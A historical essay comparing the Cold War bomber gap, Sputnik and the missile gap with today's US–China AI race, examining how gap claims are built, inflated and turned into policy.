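# Missile gaps, Sputnik and the 1980s Japan chip panic as precedents for the US–China AI race

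## What a claim of falling behind asserts, and how to check it

Politicians, officials and researchers in Washington are arguing over whether China is about to overtake the United States in artificial intelligence (AI), and both sides cite earlier scares. In *China's Sputnik moment*, Siskind (2026) writes that today's equivalent of Sputnik is an AI model trained in China. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) also start from Sputnik but conclude that "who is winning?" is the wrong question. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) instead cites the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that American experts feared and raced to close even though it did not exist.

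Most of the comparisons are to five episodes. In the mid-1950s American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would build several times more heavy bombers than it did, and the supposed American shortfall became known as the bomber gap. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans took it as proof that their country had fallen behind. Americans still use "Sputnik moment" for a rival's achievement that they see as a signal to mobilise. Between 1957 and 1961 there were warnings that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets able to carry a nuclear warhead between the two countries, but the United States never had fewer. In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard computer memory chip, and the American companies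 asked their government for protection. Japan's government also funded the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason, and some Americans feared that Japan would take the lead in AI as well.

### The parts of a gap claim

A gap claim is a public assertion that a rival is ahead, or soon will be, in a technology that matters for power or wealth. It usually includes claims about where the two sides stand now, how that will change, and what consequences the gap would have, along with a proposed remedy.

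Two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, made a short claim of this kind in November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Their warning combined a claim about the present, that Beijing is using AI to make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology, with a claim about its significance, that this dependence threatens American economic and national security. As a remedy, they asked President Trump to open federal computing resources to American developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to have government agencies use the developers' products.

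Each part of the claim needs its own kind of evidence. Anyone with access can count today's missiles or models. A projection depends on what the rival decides to do next and on what one's own country does meanwhile. Judging what a gap means requires a theory of why the lead matters, and proposing a remedy requires some reason to think it would work. Proving one part does not prove the others, as the congressional hearings of mid-2026 showed fairly clearly. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported Senator Jim Banks's view that the leading nation in AI will set the terms of the world economy and hold the military high ground. At the same hearing, members of both parties warned that the country could lose its edge unless it strengthened safeguards around AI, according to *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (IANS, 2026).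 *US must innovate faster to counter China’s tech rise, lawmakers told* (Magnier, 2026) described another hearing, where witnesses wanted investment in AI, robotics and chips and warned against research cuts. Two weeks later, *US must act quickly to counter China’s growing tech progress, lawmakers told* (Magnier, 2026) reported advice that the United States would fall well behind unless it slowed China down as well as sped itself up. Within about a month, much the same fear had led to calls for safeguards, research money and obstruction of the rival.

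One part of a claim of falling behind can be true while another is false, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose country A has 100 long-range missiles and adds 10 a year, while country B has 40 and adds 30. A leads by 60 today, but if both keep their pace, they will be level at 130 after three years, and B will lead by 190 to 150 after five. A politician in A who warned of a coming missile gap would be right about the numbers. But suppose A keeps its missiles only to deter an attack, 40 are enough to do it, and the heaviest surprise attack B could mount would destroy half of A's force. A would have 50 missiles left after such an attack today and 75 in five years, so it could still deter B after falling behind.

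That comfort depends on assumptions that the missile count leaves out. If B improves its aim enough for a surprise attack to destroy 80 per cent of A's force, only 20 of A's current 100 missiles would survive, so A is already in danger while it still leads. If B's factories build 10 missiles a year instead of 30, B never catches up. And if the product were memory chips, falling behind in the count could itself be the harm, because one country's sale is often the other's lost sale.

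Christopher Mouton, in RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), listed the gaps with China that Americans were then worrying about: hypersonic missiles, microelectronics, AI, "subversion", cobalt and "agility". His title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Americans think of using mine shafts to survive a nuclear war and immediately start to worry that the Soviets will have better ones. Mouton does not dismiss the modern gaps, but he argues that officials have to work out which of them affect national security, because otherwise every difference looks like a critical weakness.

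### Threat inflation, and the opposite mistake

Threat inflation means describing a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, whether knowingly or not. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, uses the term more narrowly, for deliberate exaggeration, and speaks of "threat emphasis" when a politician sincerely believes the danger is massive and appeals to fear to get something done. Rosenberg grants that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions. The wider meaning is easier to apply to historical cases, because the record usually shows what someone claimed and what evidence existed, but much less often what the person believed.

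A claim can also inflate a threat without being false. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, an essay on American defence politics, gives the example of someone who warns a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire about avalanches, citing people buried in the Canadian Rockies. Everything in the warning is true, but it leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is on that slope.

The opposite mistake is to describe a danger as smaller than the evidence supports, or to see it clearly and do too little. In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller calls this broader failure "underbalancing" and expects it most in fragmented states, where domestic politics constrains leaders. The Cato essay also starts from fragmentation but concludes that it leads to exaggeration. Power in the United States is divided among committees, agencies, branches of government and private groups, so anyone who wants a change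 has to raise enough alarm to move them all, and when that fails, as it usually does, raises more. I think the two accounts are compatible, because a system that is slow to answer real dangers gives people a reason to overstate them.

Honest analysts can overstate or understate a gap, usually because of secrecy. Hardly anyone outside a government can afford to count foreign missiles, so outsiders cannot check the official figure, and officials may have little evidence for it. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of work at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Garthoff blames the missile-gap overestimates on sparse intelligence combined with assumptions that leaned towards the worst case.

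Those assumptions seemed prudent. Analysts believed that an underestimate might end in defeat, while an overestimate would only leave their country overprepared. So they tended to estimate what the Soviet Union could do. A could-do estimate is the largest force that a rival's factories, materials and know-how might produce by some date. A will-do estimate adds a judgement about what the rival will choose to build, given its budget, its other worries and its confidence in the weapon. Both are useful, but it is a mistake to compare a could-do figure for the rival with the planned figure for the home side. Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, attributes most of the missile-gap misperception to this comparison.

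Estimates of what a rival will do go wrong in a different way, because analysts assume the rival shares their priorities. Garthoff calls this mirror-imaging. American estimators cared most about intercontinental weapons and assumed that Soviet planners did too. They therefore expected too many of those weapons and too few of the shorter-range bombers and missiles that the Soviet Union wanted for Europe and Asia. Garthoff also faults them for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans were partly a response to what the United States was building.

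Rivals also exaggerate their strength. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe the Soviet Union was powerful. When a rival hides its strength instead, others underestimate it.

Some sources gain from alarm. Thielmann notes that the government often hires firms to assess foreign missile defences when those same firms could win the contracts to defeat them. According to the Cato essay, alarm and spending are likely whenever the response to a danger would bring large benefits to a few and small costs to everyone. Little is likely to happen if the response would hurt a few badly and help everyone a little, and exporters may play down a danger if the response would close their market. A source's interest is a reason to check its claim, but it doesn't make the claim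 false. The American chip makers who asked for protection in the 1980s, for example, really were losing ground.

Accounts differ on how much of the exaggeration is deliberate. Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited a volume on threat inflation, compare four competing explanations: realism, which focuses on the distribution of power between states; domestic politics; psychology; and constructivism, which focuses on the shared ideas and language that make something count as a threat. The Cato essay favors domestic politics and argues that the main cause is deliberate deception by leaders. That is difficult to reconcile with Garthoff's description of analysts hedging with little information, and even Thielmann, who shows how the Air Force benefited from high estimates, says its motives are hard to establish.

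### Four questions to put to a claim

Because motives are so hard to recover, it makes more sense to ask questions that can be answered from the record: what the claimants counted, who did the counting, what was true, and what the claim led to.

Whether a country is behind can depend on what is counted, so two people can make opposite claims about a gap and both be right. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre distinguish five AI races between the United States and China, including the races to innovate, to put AI to work in the economy and to shape the technology that other countries adopt. They think the United States may have a narrow lead in the race to build AI that outthinks the smartest humans, but be in a much weaker position elsewhere.

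Checking an estimate involves asking what evidence the estimators had, what they stood to gain, and whether anyone with different interests also made an estimate. The Army and Navy consistently expected fewer Soviet missiles than the Air Force did, and came closer to the truth. Such a disagreement is more useful to an outsider than the average of the estimates, because it shows which assumption the result depends on.

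A claim of falling behind has to be checked against both what later evidence showed and what a careful person could have concluded at the time. An analyst who reasoned well from poor evidence and reached the wrong conclusion made a mistake but didn't exaggerate. Projections are harder to check, because if a country heeds a warning, acts, and the gap never opens, the warning may still have been sound. To tell that case from a false alarm, one has to find out what the rival was doing and whether the response came early enough to change it.

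The effects of a claim don't show whether it was true, since a false alarm can lead a government to fund good schools and a correct one can lead it to fund useless subsidies. Those effects can also be used to support the next claim. Liu and Widder describe such a loop in AI. American export controls led the chip company Nvidia to make a weaker processor for the Chinese market, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model on it. American officials cited that success as a reason for more controls, while Chinese state media cited the same processor as proof that controls do not work.

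### How a claim becomes policy

In Washington, a claim of a gap often starts from, or soon conflicts with, a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). An NIE is the intelligence agencies' agreed written judgment on a question, with dissents in footnotes. Its ranges and dissents are honest ways to express doubt, but they also let a politician pick the most frightening number. Thielmann cites a study that found that John F. Kennedy did this with the Air Force's missile figures before the 1960 election.

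At congressional hearings, witnesses chosen by the committee present such numbers in front of reporters. Commissions give the numbers the authority of people outside the agencies, and can change how the agencies present their own estimates. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld concluded that several emerging missile states could develop and deploy ICBMs within five years. The next year's National Intelligence Estimate was less alarmist and gave "most likely" projections beside the "could" ones. Thielmann points out that it still opened with the worst case, which was what Iran could test in the second half of the following decade.

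American trade law lets companies petition for duties against dumping, which is selling exports below cost or below the price in the home market. Officials must investigate a petition, so an industry that says it is losing to a foreign rival can get a formal government finding without first persuading Congress.

Rosenberg argues that politicians generally lose more support for seeming to underestimate a threat than for overestimating it. In the 2020 election, Donald Trump and Joe Biden each accused the other of weakness on China. But in 2012, Mitt Romney lost support after he named Russia as the country's biggest geopolitical threat and Barack Obama mocked him for it.

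A foreign rival also helps build majorities, because people can agree that it is dangerous while wanting quite different responses. After Sputnik, Eisenhower's administration and its allies in Congress passed a large education bill under the name National Defense Education Act, with votes from members whose aims for federal schooling had little in common. Rosenberg's more recent example is the BUILD Act of 2018, which created a government agency to finance development abroad. Representative Ted Yoho, who had run for Congress to get rid of foreign aid, backed the bill because of China and said he did not mind that others backed it for humanitarian reasons.

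Such coalitions are hard to control afterwards. Rosenberg warns that a member of Congress who invokes China to get more visas for skilled workers may find colleagues invoking China to restrict other immigration. Harry Truman ran into this problem after he presented aid to Greece and Turkey as part of a worldwide struggle against communism. Republicans asked why he was not doing more for the Chinese Nationalists, and in 1948 he approved money for them that he expected to go "down a rat hole", in order to protect his plans for rebuilding Europe.

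## The bomber gap and Sputnik, 1949–1958

Before the exaggerated alarms of the 1950s, American intelligence seriously underestimated the Soviet atomic program. Soviet scientists tested their first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the date American analysts considered most likely. According to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected the Russians to need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never match it.

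*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that the official forecast got worse as analysts refined it. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this five days before the first Soviet test. The National Security Archive describes a paper, written after the test and three days before Truman announced it, that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

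The analysts had reasoned mainly from the supply of uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, while some Soviet ore contained as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium, and Western governments restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. A chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, provided good evidence against this reasoning. He reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons of it a month to the Soviet Union, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons of such calcium a year. But the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which implied that the Russians lacked the ore for so large a project, and concluded that the project must be going badly. In fact, Soviet miners were already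 working deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

Steury lists this failure first among the reasons for closing the CIA office responsible for it in late 1950. The test also helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for massive military spending. Analysts had now seen what could happen to people who said the Russians needed more time, though this episode alone is not enough to explain the later overestimates.

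### How ten bombers became seven hundred

The Soviet Union had the atomic bomb by 1949 but few good ways to deliver it to American cities. Its medium bombers could reach North America only on one-way missions. At the 1954 May Day parade in Moscow, Western observers saw a four-engined jet bomber that they called the Bison. It looked comparable to the new American B-52.

The following year Soviet pilots flew Bisons past a reviewing stand in different formations. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the CIA's history of its own estimates, only 10 aircraft seem to have taken part, probably every Bison then in existence, but observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since an air force can never fly all its aircraft at once, analysts inferred that the Soviet Union might have up to 40. Arms Control Wonk (2012) gives a slightly different version, in which ten Bisons and Bears passed the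 stand six times. The Bear was a propeller-driven heavy bomber that the Soviet Union first showed publicly in July 1955.

An error of that size about the present could be corrected fairly easily, but projecting it forward produced a bigger one. In 1954 the intelligence agencies expected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. Their March 1956 National Intelligence Estimate raised that forecast to 700, with 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in operational use. Soviet factories ended up building fewer than 100 Bisons in all, and the Soviet air force kept about 100 Bears in service through the Cold War. Even with every Bison in service, the total would have been under 200.

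The estimators wrote that the Soviet Union could build this force and was likely to, but "we cannot say with confidence" that it would. They acknowledged that the forecast could be wrong if Soviet leaders decided to concentrate on missiles instead, as those leaders had done by the late 1950s at the latest. Besides factory capacity, the forecast depended on a judgement that Soviet rulers would consider it mandatory to threaten American nuclear forces and would need bombers to do it. The estimators also assumed that Soviet designers would move in orderly steps towards something like the B-52, much as American designers had.

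In 1955, according to Time, Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott sped up B-52 production by 35 per cent so that the country would have 500 of the bombers in 1958 instead of 1959. Boeing had built about 30 when he made the decision. The Air Force had already planned to have those 500, so the decision does not show that the bomber gap added 500 aircraft.

Senate Democrats wanted to go further. Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force and one of their leaders on the subject, claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in two of the five main categories of airpower and probably in two more. In June 1956 the Democrats proposed adding $1.16 billion to the Air Force budget, and Republicans offered a compromise of $500 million. *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, a newspaper report from Washington, quotes Defence Secretary Charles Wilson calling the Democrats' effort "phony" and describing the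 Bison as vastly inferior to the B-52. Another Democrat, Henry Jackson, accepted that the United States was ahead in quality but said, according to *Twining Due for New Questioning*, a press report on the Senate hearings, that the real dispute was about staying ahead in 1958 to 1960. The case for more bombers therefore depended on the forecast, for which the evidence was weakest.

### The photographs nobody could mention

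Better evidence came between 20 June and 10 July 1956, when American pilots made eight flights behind the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union, in the U-2, a reconnaissance aircraft that flew at about 69,000 feet. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons, but according to the CIA's history of the U-2 (1992), the photographs showed none at the nine long-range bomber bases the pilots had covered. The March estimate had put the number of home bases at about 25, so the photographs could not settle the total, but they made a fleet of 100 hard to believe. The White House used them to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s.

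President Eisenhower had ordered officials not to mention the U-2 to anyone outside the executive branch. The flights violated Soviet airspace, and he said that the American reaction to similar Soviet flights would be "drastic". Because of this secrecy, when the CIA began to give out lower Bison figures in November 1956, it could not say where they came from. Some members of Congress suspected that the earlier figures had been inflated to get money for the Air Force, and others that the White House had ordered the new figures to save money. Neither suspicion was unreasonable given the evidence they had.

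Symington's subcommittee reported early in 1957, after hearing 100 witnesses in 63 sessions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings*. Republican Leverett Saltonstall responded with a minority report, which the magazine printed two months later, and fellow Republican James Duff agreed with his conclusions. The published testimony ran to a million words, but the members still disagreed about the facts, and the best evidence was still secret.

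Even inside the CIA, the photographs took time to correct the numbers. The agency's U-2 history says that they ended the controversy over Soviet bomber strength, while its history of the estimates says that analysts continued to overstate bomber production significantly until the end of 1957. Both accounts can be true because the agency let so few people see the photographs that many of its own analysts had to work without them. By 1958 the projections were close to reality. Boeing kept building B-52s until 1962 and made 744 in all.

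### What Sputnik proved

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, using a version of the rocket that had made its first successful ICBM flight in August. The launch therefore confirmed that Soviet engineers could build a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms, but a second satellite, launched in November with a dog called Laika on board, weighed about half a ton.

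A usable weapon needs much more than a powerful rocket. Its warhead has to survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere, and in the August test the dummy warhead broke up on the way down. The warhead also has to land near its target, whereas a satellite only has to reach a stable orbit. The missile has to be ready to fire at short notice, but this one took hours to fuel at a large, exposed launch site. A single launch is also no evidence of how many missiles a country has or will build.

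According to American Heritage, journalists relying on experts reported that if the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite, it could hit Washington with a nuclear warhead, and that if the United States could not orbit one, it could not hit the Soviet Union. The second claim was wrong. The United States had announced a satellite project in 1955 but had given it to a new research rocket, Vanguard, to keep the project separate from military missiles. The Army had a rocket that could probably have put a small satellite in orbit in 1956, but it did not have permission to try. It got permission after Sputnik and launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958.

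Eisenhower knew most of this. He also knew from the U-2 that the bomber gap had been imaginary. On 9 October he told reporters that Sputnik posed "no additional threat to the United States", according to NASA, and he dismissed it as "one small ball in the air". He couldn't show them a U-2 photograph to support this. Nor could he easily explain an advantage his officials saw in the launch. The United States wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from satellites one day, and it was unclear whether a country could object to satellites passing overhead, as it could to aircraft. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower that the Russians might have done the United States a favour, because flying Sputnik over other countries without asking had helped to establish that space was open to everyone.

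Eisenhower's secret U-2 photographs could show test sites and airfields, but not missiles that nobody had built yet. He had good evidence for his calm about the present, but he was relying on judgement, if sound judgement, about 1960.

### How frightened Americans were

Contemporary evidence only partly supports the usual story that Sputnik threw the American public into a panic overnight. Begley points out in *The Real Sputnik Story* that the Soviet Union had announced its plans to go into space at least 20 times since 1951. On the morning after the launch, Eisenhower played golf, a Newsweek reporter in Boston found "massive indifference", and some newspapers put the story in a small box on page three. Begley thinks the myth of overnight panic displaced the reality within days.

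Surveys from the time, published in a NASA history of the period, suggest that many people knew too little about satellites to draw strategic conclusions from one. Six months before Sputnik's launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. In Baltimore, 60 per cent had heard of them but only about 17 per cent had a realistic idea of what they were, and the huge press coverage of Sputnik barely changed those figures. Asked how the Russians had managed it, 54 per cent of people there did not know, 25 per cent said the Russians tried harder, and 10 per cent said they were simply better at that kind of thing. National polls in the first weeks found much admiration and little fear, and many people were more worried about the fight over admitting black students to a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas.

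Concern grew later. The heavier second Sputnik went up in early November, and on 6 December the first Vanguard rocket to attempt a satellite launch exploded on its pad in front of television cameras. Life magazine published "The Case for Being Panicky". Gallup found that half of Americans believed the Soviet Union led in missiles and long-distance rockets, though someone can believe that a rival leads without being terrified. Eisenhower's popularity also fell sharply, although a recession that had begun in August must account for some of the fall.

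Politicians and the press reacted more strongly, and Democrats had an obvious interest in doing so. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on satellites and missiles in late November. Critics saw Eisenhower's attempts to reassure people as complacency. Historians have generally been kinder to him, because the United States was not far behind in missiles and he resisted pressure for drastic action.

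Alarm about foreign opinion had a firmer basis. Within two weeks of the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that Soviet propaganda had become more believable. Allies worried that the military balance was shifting. The analysis was preliminary and informal, but it identifies a harm that did not depend on whether the Soviet Union was really ahead. Allies who believed it was ahead might doubt American protection.

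### The Gaither Report

On 7 November 1957, four days after the second Sputnik, a panel of outside experts gave the National Security Council a secret report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. It is usually called the Gaither Report, after the panel's first director, H. Rowan Gaither, chairman of the Ford Foundation. The State Department's *Editorial Note* traces the study to a meeting in April, before the first Sputnik, when the council sought studies of fallout shelters and other civil defence. Gaither fell ill in September and Robert Sprague took over, with William Foster as co-director. The steering committee included the presidents of Williams College and the Brookings Institution, the scientist Jerome Wiesner, and men from Bell Telephone Laboratories and Airborne Instruments Laboratories. More than ninety people took part.

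The Security Resources Panel (1957) had been asked about protecting civilians, but it concluded that the best protection was to deter a Soviet attack. That meant protecting the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's long-range nuclear bombers. The panel warned that a surprise attack at a time of low tension might catch most of these bombers on the ground. By 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to make such an attack with ICBMs, and SAC would then be "almost completely vulnerable" unless plans changed. The panel thought the Soviet Union had probably already passed the United States in developing ICBMs. It also noted that the Soviet economy was more than a third the size of America's and growing one and a half times as fast, so if trends held, Soviet military spending might be double America's within a decade.

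Its most urgent recommendations were to get enough bombers into the air within 7 to 22 minutes of a warning, to spread them over more bases and build shelters for them, and to increase the first planned American ICBM force from 80 to 600. These and similar measures would cost $19 billion over five years. Another $25 billion would go on air and missile defences and nationwide fallout shelters, at a time when the entire annual defence budget was $38 billion.

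Some of the panel's advice was good even if the Soviet threat was smaller than it feared. Bombers parked close together with their crews elsewhere are vulnerable to a small force as well as a large one, and the panel said that putting them on alert would fix the immediate problem. The proposal for 600 ICBMs depended far more on the forecast, as did the panel's warning that "the next two years seem to us critical".

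In an appendix to the report, the panel also noted how few long-range jet bombers the Soviet Union had produced in recent months. Its members took this as a sign that Soviet leaders were accepting a calculated risk and shifting their effort to missiles. They were right about the shift, but the low bomber production could also have made them wonder whether the Soviet Union would build missiles as fast as it could, since it had not done so with bombers. They admitted that they had few facts, and they urged the government to collect better intelligence even at some risk.

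Some panel members also came from organisations with something to gain. Bell Laboratories, for instance, had helped develop the Nike anti-aircraft missiles that the report recommended placing around bomber bases. But anyone who knew how long crews took to get airborne could check whether the bases were vulnerable.

The report soon leaked, and Chalmers Roberts of the Washington Post described it on 20 December under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". Readers learned its most frightening conclusions but could not check the reasoning behind them in the document itself. Eisenhower refused to publish it, as did Kennedy after him. *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S.* (Gwertzman, 1973) reported that the full text came out only in January 1973, after the New York Times had asked for it and a review committee led by Eisenhower's son John had overruled the National Security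 Council. The leaked version contributed to the belief in a missile gap that Kennedy used in his 1960 campaign.

Eisenhower said that the panel's conclusions mattered no more than those of other study groups, but in January 1958 he approved further reports on missile defence, retaliatory forces and shelters. The civil defence administrator, Leo Hoegh, backed a shelter programme, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*. He argued that a country able to survive an attack would be more willing to retaliate, and therefore less likely to be attacked. He also argued that $22.5 billion for shelters was reasonable compared with the $40 billion spent on the military every year. Eisenhower never built the shelters on that scale.

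### ARPA, NASA and the education act

The main civilian responses to Sputnik were much cheaper than the Gaither programme. They also differ in how much they owed to the satellite.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was probably the most direct response to Sputnik. Neil McElroy, who became defence secretary five days after the launch, wanted a single office to run advanced space and missile-defence projects that the Army, Navy and Air Force had been fighting over. He set up ARPA in February 1958 with an initial budget of about $520 million. It lost most of its space projects within a couple of years and went on to pay for other research, including the computer network that preceded the internet.

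The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) was new mainly in its name and mission. Eisenhower signed the law creating it in July 1958, and when it opened in October it took over an aeronautics agency founded in 1915, with about 8,000 employees, three large laboratories and an annual budget of about $100 million. The US satellite project also predated Sputnik. In *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, Shanahan (2014) disputes historians' usual view that Eisenhower's space policy was a reluctant reaction to the Soviet launch. The 1955 plans support his argument on satellites, but they do not show that Congress would have created a civilian space agency in 1958 without the scare over Sputnik.

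The National Defense Education Act is the clearest case of people using Sputnik to get something they already wanted. Supporters of federal money for education had struggled for years against opposition over racial segregation, religious schools and federal control. In July 1957 the House killed a school construction bill by 208 votes to 203. Carl Elliott, a Democratic congressman from Alabama, began hearings on student aid the next month, and Eisenhower's officials were working on their own plan. After Sputnik, supporters could argue for scholarships on grounds of national defence.

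In August 1958 the House approved the final bill by 212 to 85 and the Senate by 66 to 15. Opponents came from both parties and included the Republican Barry Goldwater and the Democrat Strom Thurmond. Comparing this bill with the 1957 one may overstate Sputnik's effect, because the 1958 bill avoided school construction and its sponsors had to accept loans instead of scholarships.

The National Defense Education Act of 1958 authorised about $1 billion over four years, or roughly $250 million a year, which was less than 1 per cent of the defence budget. It included $295 million for student loans and $280 million for equipment to teach science, mathematics and foreign languages, and it provided for 5,500 graduate fellowships. Borrowers had to swear that they did not support any organisation seeking to overthrow the government, and some universities, including Harvard and Yale, withdrew from the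 loan programme in protest. Congress removed the requirement in 1962.

The act's effect is hard to separate from other causes of growth in American higher education. The number of doctorates awarded each year more than tripled between 1958 and 1970, and college enrolment about doubled in the 1960s. But the large postwar generation reached college age in those years, and other federal agencies were spending far more on university research. The loans and fellowships did help the students who received them, and the loan programme lasted, under other names, until 2017.

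The scare also boosted weapons programmes. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that after the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. They add that the government had a basis for choosing more rationally among them only after it discovered how few missiles the Soviet Union really had.

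## The missile gap, 1957–1961

In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready to fire by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash effort. American plans called for 24 Atlas missiles, the first American ICBMs, in 1960 and 65 in 1961.

In a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird, the journalist Fred Kaplan finds no solid evidence for the figure of 500. He argues that Air Force intelligence had earlier expected the Soviet Union to have 500 long-range bombers and, when they failed to appear, changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The numbers match less closely than he suggests, since the intelligence agencies' March 1956 estimate had forecast 700 heavy bombers. But he argues persuasively that even the analysts who had disproved the bomber gap still believed the Soviet Union wanted a large force aimed at the United States,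 and took Sputnik as a sign that it would build that force out of missiles.

### The estimates and the later count

The agencies revised their forecast several times over the next four years, mostly downwards. The table compares the main versions with later counts. Most of those counts come from a declassified history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, in the same volume as Kaplan's chapter.

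| Date of estimate | Agency | Projected for | Soviet ICBMs projected | Later known number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA | 1960 | 100 | 2 to 4 |
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 1960 | 500 | 2 to 4 |
| November 1957 | All agencies | End of 1962 | 500 | Between 38 and 91 |
| February 1960 (NIE 11-8-59) | Majority | Mid-1960 | 35 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Majority | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Majority | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 |
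| February 1960 | Air Force | Mid-1963 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 (NIE 11-8-60) | CIA | Mid-1963 | 400 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | Mid-1963 | 700 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | Mid-1963 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 (NIE 11-8-61) | Majority | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | 4 |
| June 1961 | State Department | Mid-1961 | 75–125 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | Mid-1961 | At least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | Mid-1961 | "A few" | 4 |
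| September 1961 (NIE 11-8/1-61) | Majority | September 1961 | 10–25 | 4 (mid-1961) |
| September 1961 | Air Force | Mid-1961 | About 50 | 4 |
| September 1961 | Majority | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | Mid-1963 | About 250 | 91 |

The 1957 figures are missile counts. From 1960 the agencies counted launchers, or missiles on launchers, which made more sense because an ICBM can't be fired without a launcher.

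The Arms Control Association reports separate CIA and Air Force projections for 1960, of 100 and 500 missiles respectively. These are hard to reconcile with Kaplan's account, in which the CIA and the Air Force agreed in November 1957 on 500 missiles by the end of 1962. The CIA's figure would be consistent with growth to that total. The Air Force's figure either comes from a separate, more alarming paper or has the wrong year.

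Historians also differ slightly on how many ICBMs the Soviet Union actually had. According to the Arms Control Association, the first went on combat duty in January 1960 and only two were in place by the end of that year. Parkinson and Potter give four for both mid-1960 and mid-1961, and most later writers follow them. The Arms Control Association is probably counting missiles while Parkinson and Potter count launchers, which can stand empty after they are finished. The counts may also differ in whether they include the test range, where crews could have fired a missile in a war. Military Wiki, a weak source, states that the four included prototypes for interim use. On either count, only the Army and Navy's June 1961 estimate of "a few" was right about the number in place at the time.

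### How the analysts reached hundreds

American radar and other sensors could follow Soviet test flights, so analysts knew more about testing than about any other part of the program. By the summer of 1958 they had detected only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile, thought this number was impossibly low and concluded that the CIA was missing tests. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, and the official forecast was that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier took the matter to Senator Stuart Symington, his former boss, and they went to see Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA.

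A committee under an Air Force colonel looked for the missing tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's informants had been counting shorter-range missiles, which the same radar in Turkey could detect. Lanphier was right that six tests were too few for a force of 100 missiles, but the forecast of 100 was wrong. CIA analysts took months to accept this because they could not tell how long to wait before concluding that the forecast buildup was not going to happen.

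In August 1959 a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft reviewed the evidence for Dulles. The previous year its members had expected the Soviet Union to have made 30 to 40 test flights by then. It had made 25, and they concluded that the program was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. They still thought that 400 to 500 missiles might be operational by late 1962, because the tests had gone well and it seemed natural that a country with a working ICBM would deploy it widely. But the Soviet missile was twice as bulky as the Atlas, needed a rail line and at least five tank cars of propellant, and could not hold its fuel for long. Soviet leaders decided to build very few and wait for a better one, although the rocket remained excellent for launching spacecraft.

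Analysts also used factory capacity to estimate the number of Soviet missiles. The low end of the February 1960 estimate was based on what one missile plant might produce, and the high end on what two might. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) calculated that one large factory that began work in early 1959 could reach 10 to 15 missiles a month after about 18 months and make 200 to 300 by mid-1961. Subtracting those used for tests and space launches left 125 to 200 for military use. The analysts had not identified the factory. They also believed that the pace of deployment depended on how fast the Soviet Union could build launch sites, rather than on missile production.

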